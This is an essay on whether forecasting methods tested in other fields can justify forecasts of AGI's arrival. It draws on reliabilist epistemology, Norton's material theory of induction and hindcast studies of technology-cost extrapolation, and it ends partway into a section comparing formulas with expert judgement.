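# Can tested forecasting methods replace a track record in AI forecasting?

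## What does it mean to trust a forecasting method instead of a forecaster's record?

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach particular abilities and what will follow. The most discussed question is when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, will arrive. Governments and companies plan around the forecasts, which differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that forecasts from prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power centred on the 2030s, while a large survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047 for a closely related milestone.

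When experts disagree, people often look at each expert's outcome track record, meaning their past forecasts on the subject scored against what happened. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting when AGI will arrive, because it has not arrived yet.

Suppose an engineer and an economist both advise a minister. The engineer expects AGI around 2030, based on long experience building AI systems. The economist has never worked on AI and expects it around 2036, a date found by measuring how fast some ability of AI systems has grown and extending that growth to the year it reaches the human level. The economist says that researchers have tested this procedure on other technologies and that it did well. Real forecasts differ by about as much. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his forecast to about 2030, while the AI researcher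 Andrej Karpathy described AGI as a decade away.

The minister has to decide whether to give the economist's date extra weight because of the procedure behind it. Here, a method is a learned forecasting procedure specific enough for another person to apply. It is validated if someone has scored its forecasts against known outcomes in at least one field.

### Reliable processes

The economist might draw on the view now called process reliabilism, which Goldman set out in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). It holds that a belief is justified if it came from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Some older theories looked instead to the believer's state of mind, holding for instance that a belief is justified when the person cannot doubt it. Goldman replied that during the Watergate affair some people may have been unable to doubt Nixon's honesty, however damaging the evidence, and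 that this would not have justified their belief, because of how they had formed it. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce false beliefs, whereas eyesight, memory and careful reasoning usually produce true ones.

On this view, justification comes in degrees. Someone who saw a mountain goat clearly from 30 yards has a better-justified belief than someone who glimpsed it from far away, because close looks go wrong less often. A conclusion drawn from a random sample is likewise better justified than one drawn from a narrow part of the population. Goldman left vague what share of the beliefs a process produces must be true for the process to justify them, but it is well above half and can be less than 100%, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008). So a forecast can be justified and still turn out wrong. If AGI does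 arrive in 2030, the engineer will have been right, but that won't settle which of the two advisers had better grounds.

Only a type of process can have a success rate such as 80%, because a single forecast is either right or wrong. Someone therefore has to decide how broadly to define the type, and Goldman admitted that he had no precise rule for this. If the type is defined so narrowly that it includes only one forecast, its reliability is either 100% or zero. The economist's forecast is an example of continuing a measured trend, but it also belongs to two narrower types: continuing a trend in AI test scores, and continuing such a trend for ten years from 2026. These types may have very different success rates. *Reliabilism and Its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) counts this "generality problem" among the main challenges to the theory.

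Reliability also differs from a tally of past results. Alston points out in *Goldman on Epistemic Justification* that an instrument nobody has ever used could be highly reliable, and a bad instrument used once might happen to give a correct reading. Reliability depends on how the process would do over a long and varied run of cases. A track record is therefore evidence of reliability, but weak evidence if it is short or its cases are all alike. Philosophers disagree over which cases to include. Beddor mentions two options, situations close to the believer's own and situations that are normal for the process. If AI progress is unlike earlier technical change, a method could have an excellent record in normal conditions and none in the conditions that matter to the minister.

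### Good methods with bad inputs

A forecasting method starts from other beliefs, for instance about last year's test scores or the price of chips. No such method can guarantee true results by itself, since even flawless deduction from a false premise may end in a false conclusion. Goldman therefore required only that such a process be conditionally reliable, meaning that a sufficient proportion of its outputs are true given that its inputs are true. Its outputs are justified only if the beliefs that went in were justified too, and those beliefs must in turn trace back to processes such as eyesight, which starts from light rather than from other beliefs.

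If a method gives a true result 90% of the time when its inputs are true, but its inputs are true only half the time, it will reach a true result from true inputs in 45% of cases (0.9 × 0.5). Any other true results come from mistakes that happen to cancel out.

Bad inputs are a practical worry in AI forecasting. Sarma and colleagues cite a test by Deng and colleagues (2024) on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam used to compare language models. GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions may have been in its training data. A date extrapolated from such scores is unjustified if the analyst has no good reason to think that they measure the ability in question, even if the extrapolation itself is perfect.

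One might still want to defend the analyst because, as Goldman saw, a person who reasons soundly from bad beliefs has done as well as anyone could from that starting point. Goldman called this lesser standing "Terminal-Phase Reliabilism" but denied that it is enough for knowledge, which needs a sound history from the beginning. A sound last step is of little use to the minister, who wants a date that is likely to be right.

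Goldman discussed another difficulty in a note: a long chain of reasoning can be very unreliable even when every step is reliable. If each step is independently right 90% of the time, all the steps in a five-step chain will be right 59% of the time, and all the steps in a ten-step chain 35% of the time. Goldman's principles would still count the final belief as justified. He replied that he was describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem, and that a stricter theory might avoid it. Forecasters need the stricter theory because they care about how often the final answer is right.

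A reliable process can also fail to justify a belief when a person holds evidence against it. In Goldman's example, Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that time are false. The story is made up and the memories are accurate, yet Jones is not justified in relying on those memories while he ignores what his parents told him. Similarly, an economist who has strong reasons to think that AI progress is about to slow cannot set them aside just because extrapolation generally works.

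### Methods that people learn

Goldman's 1988 paper *Strong and Weak Justification* uses "process" for basic, built-in ways of forming beliefs and "method" for explicit inference, such as statistical analysis or the use of instrument readings. Extrapolating a growth curve is a method in this sense, because people have to learn it, unlike eyesight or memory. Mattey's *Reliabilism*, a set of lecture notes on that paper, gives the conditions under which a method strongly justifies a belief. The method must be reliable, and the person must have acquired it in a way that is itself reliable or tends to yield reliable methods. The person must also neither believe nor have good reason to believe that the method is unreliable.

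The condition on how a method is acquired rules out some methods that have a perfect success rate. Someone who wants to know how many planets there are might read tea leaves one Friday at exactly 2:17 and get the right answer. If the procedure works only at that moment and nobody can use it again, its success rate is 100%. Goldman answered that the person's real method was reading tea leaves, since nobody thinks of the time as part of the method, and that nobody could have learned the narrower method in a suitable way. Similarly, an analyst who tries forty formulas on past data and keeps the one that fits has a method with a perfect score so far, but acquired it in a poor way.

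In the same paper, Goldman imagined a member of a pre-scientific culture who predicts events by a method such as astrology. Everyone there approves of the method, and this person has no means of finding its flaw. The person is blameless, or "weakly" justified, but lacks "strong" justification because the method does not work. Similarly, if most AI forecasters used the economist's method, that would excuse the economist but would not by itself make the date more likely to be right.

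How well a procedure works may also depend on what its user already believes. In *Cognition and Epistemic Reliability*, Hatfield (1986) objected to Goldman that searching one's memory for things that fit a new belief has no success rate of its own. The search leads towards the truth if most of the person's existing beliefs are true, and away from it if most are false. Forecasting by recalling similar past events has the same problem, because the forecast depends on which events come to mind.

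Alston questioned whether one minimum success rate should apply to every subject. People accept a much lower rate for explaining another person's motives than for seeing what is in front of them, because motives are hard to find out. Alston thought this reasonable so long as some absolute floor remained. A lower minimum would make AGI forecasts easier to justify, but the minister, whose budget depends on the date, would still need an estimate of the actual success rate.

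### Judging from outside

On Goldman's theory, a belief can be justified even if the believer cannot show that it is. For example, people who have forgotten their original evidence for a belief may still be justified in holding it. This does not help the minister, who has to judge someone else's forecast and needs signs of reliability that an outsider can see.

A later version of the theory, approved-list reliabilism, describes how people make such judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they first form opinions about which processes are reliable, based on the records of those processes, and build mental lists of approved and disapproved ones. When they later evaluate a particular belief, they consider which process produced it and check the lists. The belief passes if its process is on the approved list or strongly resembles one that is.

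The account is partly an answer to a puzzle from the philosopher Laurence BonJour, in which a man named Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. One day the power leads him to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour expected readers to find the belief unjustified, although the process behind it is reliable. Approved-list reliabilists say readers react this way because Norman's power resembles extrasensory perception, which most people have already dismissed.

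The economist is asking for the same treatment, but in their favour. Extrapolation is on the approved list because of how it performed with other technologies, so the minister must decide whether extrapolating an AI trend is similar enough to those uses. That depends on how robust the method's reliability is and on local facts about AI. The list is also only as good as the testing behind it. Approved-list reliabilism explains what people count as justified, and people can approve a bad process, as the astrologer's neighbours did.

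Goldman addressed the outsider's problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), where he described an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skills or methods to apply them successfully to new questions there. His later paper *Expertise* (2018) explored defining an expert as someone who can help laypeople with problems they could not solve alone. The economist could count as an expert under both accounts, because they tie expertise to skill and not just to past successes. But Goldman thought that past records might be the best evidence a layperson has for recognising an expert. A layperson who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Laypeople can judge a forecaster's skill at new questions by earlier ones that have since been answered, but the minister has no answered questions about AGI.

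### Why nobody can score AGI forecasts

Forecasters mostly state probabilities, so the usual counterpart to a share of true beliefs is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Measures of accuracy such as the Brier score also reward forecasters for distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

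Both measures need a good number of resolved questions, meaning forecasting questions whose answers are now known. Sarma and colleagues attribute the lack of validation mainly to AGI being a one-time event that has not occurred. An early predicted date is proved wrong if it passes without AGI, but no method of producing dates can yet be shown to work. Old predictions help little, because most were informal, had vague targets and went untracked. Armstrong and Sotala (2015), cited in the RAND review, analysed 95 predictions about AI timelines and could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from earlier forecasts that had failed.

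Even if AGI arrives, two honest judges might disagree about whether a forecast of it was correct. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two milestones sound similar. AI abilities also grow unevenly. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system beating people in 80% of fields may be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

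It is also unclear whose skill should count in the meantime. AI researchers know the subject but have no special training in forecasting. Superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions, are skilled at forecasting but have no special knowledge of AI. The RAND team found no empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise over the other. The influential models of AI timelines usually come from a single team or person, and no one has systematically tried to reproduce their results. The RAND team also ranked signals by robustness, rating trends in computing power high and specific dates low, but these ratings reflect how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they predict. Language models drafted most of the review's text, with researchers directing and checking it. Its central point can be verified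 independently, because the AI being forecast has not arrived and predictions of its arrival date cannot yet be scored.

### Three methods and two kinds of transfer

A forecast date for AGI can then have a tested basis only if the method behind it has been tested on other questions. Three methods are candidates. In trend extrapolation, a forecaster continues a quantity's past rate of change. In comparison with past cases, the forecaster picks a set of cases that seem similar, called a reference class, and uses their outcomes to set a starting probability. In decomposition, the forecaster splits a question into parts, estimates each part and combines the estimates. Researchers can test all three without waiting for the future by running a hindcast, in which they apply a method to data only up to a past date and compare its forecast with what followed.

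Good results in such tests bear on AGI only if further assumptions hold. One is domain transfer, which means that a method that is reliable in one field is reliable in another. Another is horizon transfer, which means that a method that is reliable over short periods is reliable over long ones. Suppose extrapolation has done well at forecasting the price of solar panels one year ahead. Using it to forecast AI test scores one year ahead assumes domain transfer, and using it to forecast solar panel prices twenty years ahead assumes horizon transfer. The economist's date requires both assumptions because it is in a new field and ten years off. Evidence for one assumption does not establish the other. As Sarma and colleagues warn, a forecaster may be well calibrated on next year's AI test scores but badly calibrated on AGI.

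## When does a method's success in one field count in another?

The economist wants the minister to trust a date for AGI because the procedure behind it worked on other technologies. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The method was reliable in the fields where researchers tested it.
2. The economist used that same method for the AI forecast.
3. AI resembles those fields in whatever made the method reliable.
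4. So the AI forecast is credible, meaning about as likely to be right as the method's forecasts in the tested fields.

Scoring old forecasts can show that a method worked in one field, but not whether forecasters in another field are using the same method or whether it would work there. "Trend extrapolation" may be one name for several procedures with different success rates. The method may also have worked for solar panels because of something specific to them.

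Philosophers disagree about how much people must know about a new field before relying on a method tested in other fields. Some think a record of success across a wide enough range of fields can justify using the method, even if nobody knows why it works. Others think only facts about the new field can justify using it.

### Robust reliability

The more permissive view draws on strategic reliabilism, which is related to Goldman's theory but evaluates ways of reasoning instead of single beliefs. In *Strategic Reliabilism*, Bishop and Trout (2008) measure the reliability of a way of reasoning by the share of its judgements that are true across the problems a person can expect to use it on. Since nobody can check all of these problems, a tester scores a representative sample.

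A way of reasoning is robustly reliable if it applies to many problems and works about equally well on each kind that a person can recognise beforehand. Eyesight, for example, is usually reliable, but people often misjudge colours in artificial light. They can tell when the light is artificial, so they could decide not to trust their colour vision there. Their remaining colour judgements would be more reliable, but they would make fewer of them and would have to keep checking the lighting.

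A minister can also tell in advance that a question is about AI, and extrapolation could forecast well on average across all technologies but poorly on AI. Robustness makes that less likely, because a method that has done about equally well on every kind of problem so far would have to fail for the first time on AI.

The best evidence that a way of reasoning can be this robust comes from statistical prediction rules, simple formulas that turn a few measurements into a prediction. Bishop and Trout (2005), in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, describe one that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published in 1965. It adds three scores from a personality questionnaire and subtracts two others. A patient with a total above 45 counts as psychotic, and one below 45 as neurotic. The rule classified 70% of 861 patients correctly. The 29 people who judged patients from the same questionnaire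 were right between 55% and 67% of the time, and the experienced psychologists among them did no better than the students.

Grove and Meehl (1996) searched for every study that had compared such rules with human judgement on the same cases, without giving the rule more information than the people had. They found 136, on subjects including medical diagnosis, success in training, parole violations and bankruptcy. The rule clearly won in 64 studies, the results were about equal in another 64, and the people clearly won in eight. Those eight had nothing obvious in common, so they did not identify a subject in which experts should ignore the rules. Bishop (2000), in *In Praise of Epistemic Irresponsibility*, wrote that formulas had beaten experts at social prediction in every study. Grove and Meehl's count supports the weaker claim that rules usually match or beat experts.

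Dawes and Corrigan (1974) gave the measurements random weights, controlling only whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, and the formulas still beat the experts. Bishop explains this by a statistical result called the flat maximum principle. The exact weights hardly matter if even the best formula is only moderately accurate, each measurement has some predictive value, and the measurements overlap, as school grades and test scores do.

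This helps explain how a rule can keep working in a new place. Weights fitted to one group of students will be slightly wrong for the next, but the rule loses little accuracy as long as good grades still predict success. Universities can learn from thousands of past students which measurements predict success, but AGI forecasters have no past arrivals of AGI to learn from. An analyst who extends a single trend also has no overlapping measurements to compensate for an error in its slope. The studies are a good reason to prefer explicit formulas to impressions on recurring problems, but they did not test extrapolation.

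Bishop and Trout also discuss a case in which nobody has tested the rule in the new field. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide uses twelve facts about offenders to predict whether they will be violent again. Its developers worked mainly with violent psychiatric patients in one Canadian institution, but it also worked in later tests on criminals in the United States and on people who were not psychiatric patients. As far as Bishop and Trout knew, nobody had tried it on violent criminals in India. Should officials there use it if they have to decide before anyone can test it?

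Bishop and Trout think the officials should use the guide. It may well be less accurate in India than in Canada, but their only alternative is their own judgement, which is equally untested on this problem and has done worse in similar places. Perhaps neither the guide nor their judgement would beat chance. The same reasoning would favour the economist's date over the engineer's hunch, provided that extrapolation has beaten expert judgement elsewhere. This helps a minister who must pick one of the two dates, but it does not show that either is accurate enough to plan a budget around.

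### The broken-leg problem

Suppose a formula predicts very well whether a man will go to the cinema each week, and then he breaks his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula that week. Psychologists use the term "broken leg problem" for the problem of deciding whether a case is special enough to overrule a tested rule.

People override prediction rules too often. In a study by Leli and Filskov (1984), which Bishop and Trout cite, a formula correctly diagnosed 83% of cases of progressive brain dysfunction. Clinicians with the same data got no more than 63% right. When they also saw the formula's results, they got at most 75% right, so they would have done better to copy its answers.

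One reason is that explanations are easy to invent. For years people blamed infantile autism on mothers who rejected their children, and their evidence was that parents of autistic children could remember times when they had not been accepting. A story like this makes people feel they understand, so they think they know when a rule will fail.

Experts sometimes improve on a formula's predictions when they have a theory that has itself predicted well. Doctors understand why three of the four measurements in one formula for prostate cancer are informative, so they may be able to recognise a patient for whom its prediction is wrong. A formula for predicting whether sex offenders will reoffend needs correcting if it gives an offender who has died a chance above zero. Bishop and Trout advise people without knowledge this reliable to keep following the formula well beyond the point that feels reasonable.

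People who reject extrapolation because AI is unlike anything before it are claiming to have found a "broken leg", a special fact that justifies overriding the forecast. One critic might argue that progress will outrun the trend because AI systems will speed up AI research, and another that it will fall behind because developers will run short of electricity or data. Both arguments are plausible, so the minister should ask each critic what other predictions have come from the same theory and how large an effect it implies. AI's novelty alone is also a poor reason to prefer the engineer's forecast, because the engineer's experience comes from earlier AI systems and may be just as out of date.

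Still, the evidence against overruling formulas comes from people who did so in the kinds of cases where the formulas had already proved accurate. The cinema formula had worked on that same man. Extrapolation has no such record of predicting when AGI will arrive, so disputing the economist's date takes less evidence than overruling the cinema formula. Bishop and Trout themselves recommend testing a rule against experts before using it on an important problem in a new field, and updating it as the world changes. They defend using an untested rule only when such a test is impossible.

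### Norton's material theory

Can a record in other fields support a forecast about AI if nobody knows what those fields share with AI? Norton (2003) compares two inferences in *A Material Theory of Induction*. The first is that all samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C because some do. The second is that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. Chemists trust the inference about bismuth so much that textbooks give an element's melting point based on a few measurements. The inference about wax is weak. Both go from "some" to "all", so their form cannot explain why one is stronger.

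Norton explains the difference by chemistry. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which need not all melt at the same temperature. The rule about elements can still fail, because some, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points.

Norton concludes that facts license every inductive inference and that these facts hold only in particular domains, which he sums up as "All induction is local." Adding a condition to a universal rule, such as that inferring from some to all works only for uniform kinds of thing, doesn't seem to save it. "Uniform" would have to be defined without mentioning particular facts about bismuth or wax, and the only definition left seems to be "kinds for which the rule works".

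Norton applies this to reliable methods too. To believe that a method is reliable is to believe something about the world as well as about the method. No gambling method reliably beats a casino, because the casino designs its games to prevent that. Reading a sacrificed animal's entrails cannot foretell events, even with perfect technique, though it might indicate the health of the animal's flock.

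Whether extrapolation works also depends on the facts of the case. In *The Material Theory of Induction, Briefly* (2019), Norton gives the example of inferring from past snowy winters that future winters will be snowy. This is a good inference where the climate is stable and a bad one where it is warming. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2025), Norton adds that climate scientists' specific analysis justifies people in expecting the warming itself to continue, and that a general principle that past regularities persist would not be enough.

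On this view, the economist's record with other technologies cannot justify the AI forecast by itself. The economist needs a fact about AI to support the extrapolation, perhaps that developers will keep adding computing power at the recent rate and that test scores will keep responding as they have. If that is false, success with solar panels does not help.

The theory has a practical advantage because it gives analysts a fact to check. Nobody can say how risky it is in general to continue a trend, but an analyst can investigate whether chip factories and power stations will be able to support another ten years of growth. Norton describes this as moving the risk from a general pattern of inference to a fact.

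The claim that AI resembles the tested fields therefore needs a particular shared fact to support it. Norton (2021), in *Author's responses*, discusses a comparison between a general besieging a city and a doctor treating a tumour with radiation. Both can divide their forces and attack from several sides, but this similarity supports very little. The comparison would support more if, in both cases, the harm to bystanders or healthy tissue grew faster than the force applied, because dividing the force would then reduce the total harm. Similarly, a steady rise on a chart in both AI scores and solar panel output is weak evidence that a forecasting method that worked for solar panels will work for AI. A shared reason for the rise would be better evidence.

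### Objections to Norton

The claim that samples of an element generally have the same properties is itself a generalisation, so some further fact must support it, and so on. As de Grefte recounts in *Epistemic Benefits of the Material Theory of Induction*, Peter Achinstein, Thomas Kelly and John Worrall have all argued that this chain of supporting facts must end somewhere, and that some universal principle may be needed after all. Norton answered that the findings of a mature science support one another like the stones of an arch, and that all eventually depend on observation. He accepts that this support is sometimes circular but considers the circularity harmless.

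Even if this is right about chemistry, it may not help AI forecasters much. Chemists can support a claim about bismuth with two centuries of connected findings. The study of AI progress is young, and forecasters have fewer well-supported facts about what drives it.

As a compromise, the philosopher Alan Baker proposed that people could treat a general pattern of inference as a default and rely on it until they have a reason to stop. This is close to Bishop and Trout's attitude to tested rules. Norton objected that a default must be right most of the time, and that "all observed Fs have been G, so the next F will be G" is nearly always wrong if F and G can be anything. The usual example, that the next emerald will be green, works because someone who knows about emeralds chose it.

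This objection has less force against a tested method. Researchers can measure whether extrapolation is right most of the time in fields that were not chosen for their good results. Success in many unrelated fields would be some evidence of a common cause, even if nobody has identified it. Bishop and Trout assume that successful rules depend on something like this, a stable network of causes that does not usually vanish without warning. Norton allows that some facts justify inferences over a wide range of cases, and that they can do so even if nobody knows them. So the two sides could agree that success in many fields is evidence of a fact that holds widely, but they would still disagree about how confident anyone should be that it holds for AI.

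*Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* reports Kelly's suggestion that the natural place to challenge Norton is where people seem to reason well without knowing any relevant local facts. The paper defends Norton against Richard Dawid's version of this criticism. A forecaster who extends a straight line of AI scores without knowing why it is straight may be an example of such reasoning. Norton's general position is that the inference is good if a suitable fact exists, whether or not anyone knows it, and a fallacy if it doesn't. This position is consistent, but a minister who wants to know whether the inference is good must still look for the fact.

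Reiss (2019), in *What Are the Drivers of Induction?*, agrees that universal patterns fail and that facts matter, but thinks that values and methodological norms matter too. Scientists also use assumptions they know to be idealised. Social scientists, for instance, often assume that people are rational. Norton replied that whether an assumption is close enough to the truth to support a conclusion does not depend on anyone's purposes. Before the first atomic test, the possibility of a chain reaction that would destroy the planet was a reason for alarm, but the alarm did not change how strongly the evidence supported that possibility. Similarly, a minister who fears early AGI has a reason to prepare for 2030, but the fear is not evidence that AGI will arrive then.

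### One name, many methods

Even if AI resembles the tested fields, a method's success there supports the economist's forecast only if the economist used the same method that researchers tested. This is easy to check with Goldberg's rule, because any two people who put the same five scores into it will get the same answer. Bishop quotes Meehl, who defined a statistical prediction as one that a clerical worker could carry out once the data are in. Most forecasting methods leave more to the user's judgment.

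In an extrapolation, the analyst chooses what to measure, which years to include, what kind of curve to fit and what level to count as success. Norton points out that there is no universal rule for picking the simplest curve. A straight line in one variable becomes a curve if the analyst rescales that variable, and someone studying growth will use an exponential where someone studying a cycle will use a sine wave. Knowledge of the subject guides these choices, so two analysts with different beliefs about AI may use different curves and both call the result trend extrapolation.

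The choice of curve can greatly change a forecast. Suppose an AI system's score on a test rose from 20% to 50% in three years, and an analyst wants to know when it will reach 99%. On a straight line, the score gains ten points a year and reaches 99% in about five years. On an exponential curve, it multiplies by 2.5 every three years and gets there in just over two years. On an S-shaped logistic curve, the odds of a correct answer quadruple every three years. They have risen from 1:4 to 1:1 and would take about ten more years to reach 99:1. All three curves fit both data points exactly, so an analyst who already expects AGI soon, or late, can choose one that supports that view.

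Forecasters have similar freedom when they compare a case with past ones. Bishop and Trout discuss a philosopher who is asked to write an article in six months and wonders whether that is enough time. They recommend starting from how long similar articles have taken. But the philosopher must decide which articles were similar, and may leave out the slow ones because the children were small then or the teaching load was heavy. Bishop and Trout warn that such adjustments can bring back the optimism the comparison was meant to remove. In decomposition, the analyst chooses the parts, and may forget one or count the same obstacle twice.

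The methods can still be useful, but a record is evidence only about the procedure that was tested. If researchers tested straight-line extrapolation of prices over one year, the economist can claim their record only by making the choices in the same way, preferably from instructions written before anyone saw the resulting date. The minister could test the instructions by giving them, with the same data, to several analysts who work separately. If their dates are ten years apart, the instructions do not yet describe a single method.

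Deciding how finely to describe the method raises the generality problem again, which reliabilists have not agreed on how to solve. A broad description such as "extending trends" gives a long record that mixes good procedures with bad ones. A narrow one such as "fitting a logistic curve to AI test scores over ten years" is more relevant but may have no record. A reasonable compromise is to specify every choice that would noticeably change the forecast and leave out the rest. This at least prevents the economist from choosing the description after seeing which one has the best score.

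### How uncertain is the success rate in a new field?

Even a precisely specified method will do better in some fields than in others. Suppose researchers have tested such a method in several fields, and its forecasts were right 80% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between fields. What success rate should we expect in a field where nobody has tried it?

If the rates roughly follow a bell curve and the new field is a random draw from the same population, a standard formula gives a 95% prediction interval:

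80 ± *t* × 5 × √(1 + 1/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of fields tested. The multiplier *t* is larger when *n* is small, because a few fields give only a rough estimate of the true spread. It is 2.78 for five fields and 2.05 for thirty.

| Fields tested | Likely range for the method's average over all fields | Likely range for one new field |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74–86% | 65–95% |
| 30 | 78–82% | 70–90% |

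Testing more fields quickly makes the estimate of the average more precise, but it narrows the prediction for a new field much less. Even with unlimited tested fields, the range for a new field would still be about 70–90%, because fields differ.

More trials in the same fields do not remove this spread either. Suppose the researchers scored 1,000 forecasts in each of five fields. An analyst who pooled all 5,000 would report a success rate of 79–81%. That range is accurate for the five fields together, but the range for a sixth field is still about 65–95%. The economist should therefore tell the minister how many forecasts were right, how many fields the record covers, and how much the results varied between fields.

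The calculation also assumes that AI is a typical new field. Researchers tend to test methods where long, clean data records exist, so the tested fields may be unusually predictable. If AI lacks whatever made the method work in those fields, the method's success rate in AI could be 40%, and more tests in those fields would not reveal this. The economist can quote the 65–95% range only after giving reasons, based on facts about AI, to think that AI resembles the tested fields.

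## How accurate is trend extrapolation outside AI?

The economist's premise is that extrapolation worked well for other technologies. Most tests of this premise use prices, because many products have long price records and money is a common unit.

Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the price. If a product gets 10% cheaper every year, its price falls by a smaller amount each time, from $100 to $90 to $81, but the logarithm falls by the same amount. A chart of the logarithm is therefore a straight line, which analysts can extend. They can draw the line by regression, which finds the line closest to all the past points, or they can start from the latest point and apply the average yearly change so far.

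An analyst running a hindcast on prices from 1970 to 2000 might use the first ten years to forecast each of the next twenty, then move the starting point forward a year and repeat. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the whole record, because a flexible enough formula can match almost any past data and still forecast badly.

### Moore's law, Wright's law and their rivals

Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Forecasters use a more general form, in which the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplanes, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. If production suddenly speeds up, costs should fall faster under Wright's law but not under Moore's.

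In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran hindcasts of Moore's law, Wright's law and four rivals on 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. One rival predicted cost from each year's output, assuming that savings came only from large-scale production. Another used both yearly output and total past output. A third, from the economist William Nordhaus, combined Moore's law with Wright's, and the fourth was Wright's law with a one-year delay.

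Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close behind. The formula based only on yearly output did worse at short horizons, and the one that combined yearly and total output did worse at long horizons. Nordhaus's formula matched past costs well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the final comparison excluded it. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so knowing the best law does not tell an analyst how predictable a new product will be.

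The two leading laws did about equally well because production of nearly every technology grew exponentially. If total output doubles every five years, a constant percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a constant percentage fall per year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) also found the two laws similarly accurate, using data on 51 products. Its test gave Wright's law the actual production figures for later years, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. Neither test shows which law would do better if production stopped growing exponentially.

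Simple methods have also done well on other kinds of data. In the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis started, entrants forecast the withheld final part of business and economic series. The first competition, published in 1982, used 1,001 series. Complicated statistical methods were on average no more accurate than simple ones such as exponential smoothing, which gives recent values the most weight. The third, published in 2000 with 3,003 series, had much the same result. Complex methods did better in later competitions. A combination of exponential smoothing and a neural network won the fourth in 2018, and machine-learning methods took the top places in the fifth, on Walmart sales, in 2020. Even for yearly series, these competitions tested forecasts only up to six years ahead, and the economist's date is ten years away.

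### How quickly errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of an extrapolation should be at each horizon. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

*yₜ* = *yₜ₋₁* + *μ* + *nₜ*

Here *yₜ* is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, *μ* is the average yearly change, and *nₜ* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Shocks have lasting effects, so after an unusually bad year, costs continue from their new level instead of returning to the old trend line.

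If an analyst estimates *μ* from *m* yearly changes and forecasts *τ* years ahead, the variance of the error is:

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from misjudging the slope, and it grows with the square of the horizon because a slope mistake adds the same amount to the forecast's error every year. With ten years of data, misjudging the slope is the larger source of error in forecasts more than ten years ahead.

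Farmer and Lafond estimated *K* at 0.15 for solar panels. With ten years of data, the variance five years ahead is 0.0225 × (5 + 2.5), or about 0.17. Its square root is 0.41, so a typical error is a factor of *e*^0.41, or about 1.5. Twenty years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (20 + 40) = 1.35, and a typical error is a factor of 3.2. If the forecast cost is $1, the actual cost will be between about 31 cents and $3.20 roughly two-thirds of the time.

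An error in a cost forecast also implies an error in the date when the cost will reach a given level. For solar panels, the typical error after twenty years is a factor of 3.2. At 10% a year, costs take about 11 years to fall that far, so a forecast that panels will reach some price in twenty years could easily be off by a decade. Transistors had larger shocks, with *K* at 0.24, but their cost fell by about 40% a year. The same formula gives a typical error of a factor of 6.4 after twenty years, which is less than four years of progress for transistors. A fast trend can therefore give a more precise date than a slow one, if the trend continues.

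Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each using only six years of costs and looking up to twenty years ahead. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied, probably because shocks come in runs, so that one year of slow progress tends to follow another. A version of the model that allows for this matched the errors well. The agreement is partly built in, because they chose the strength of this effect to fit the same errors, but they adjusted only one number for all the technologies and horizons. In the solar example, this version raises the typical error to a factor of about 1.7 at five years and 4.7 at twenty.

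Trend extrapolations up to eleven years ahead showed no significant tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress. At longer horizons, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast, though fewer technologies had records long enough to test.

Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year, which gives roughly $0.30 in 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the 2023 cost at $0.26 in 2020 dollars. The forecast was good, but it covered a single product that had been getting cheaper for decades.

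### Formulas against experts

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared extrapolation with expert judgement on six energy technologies. They collected experts' past cost forecasts, produced others from Moore's and Wright's laws using data from before the forecast date, and checked both against actual costs in 2019.

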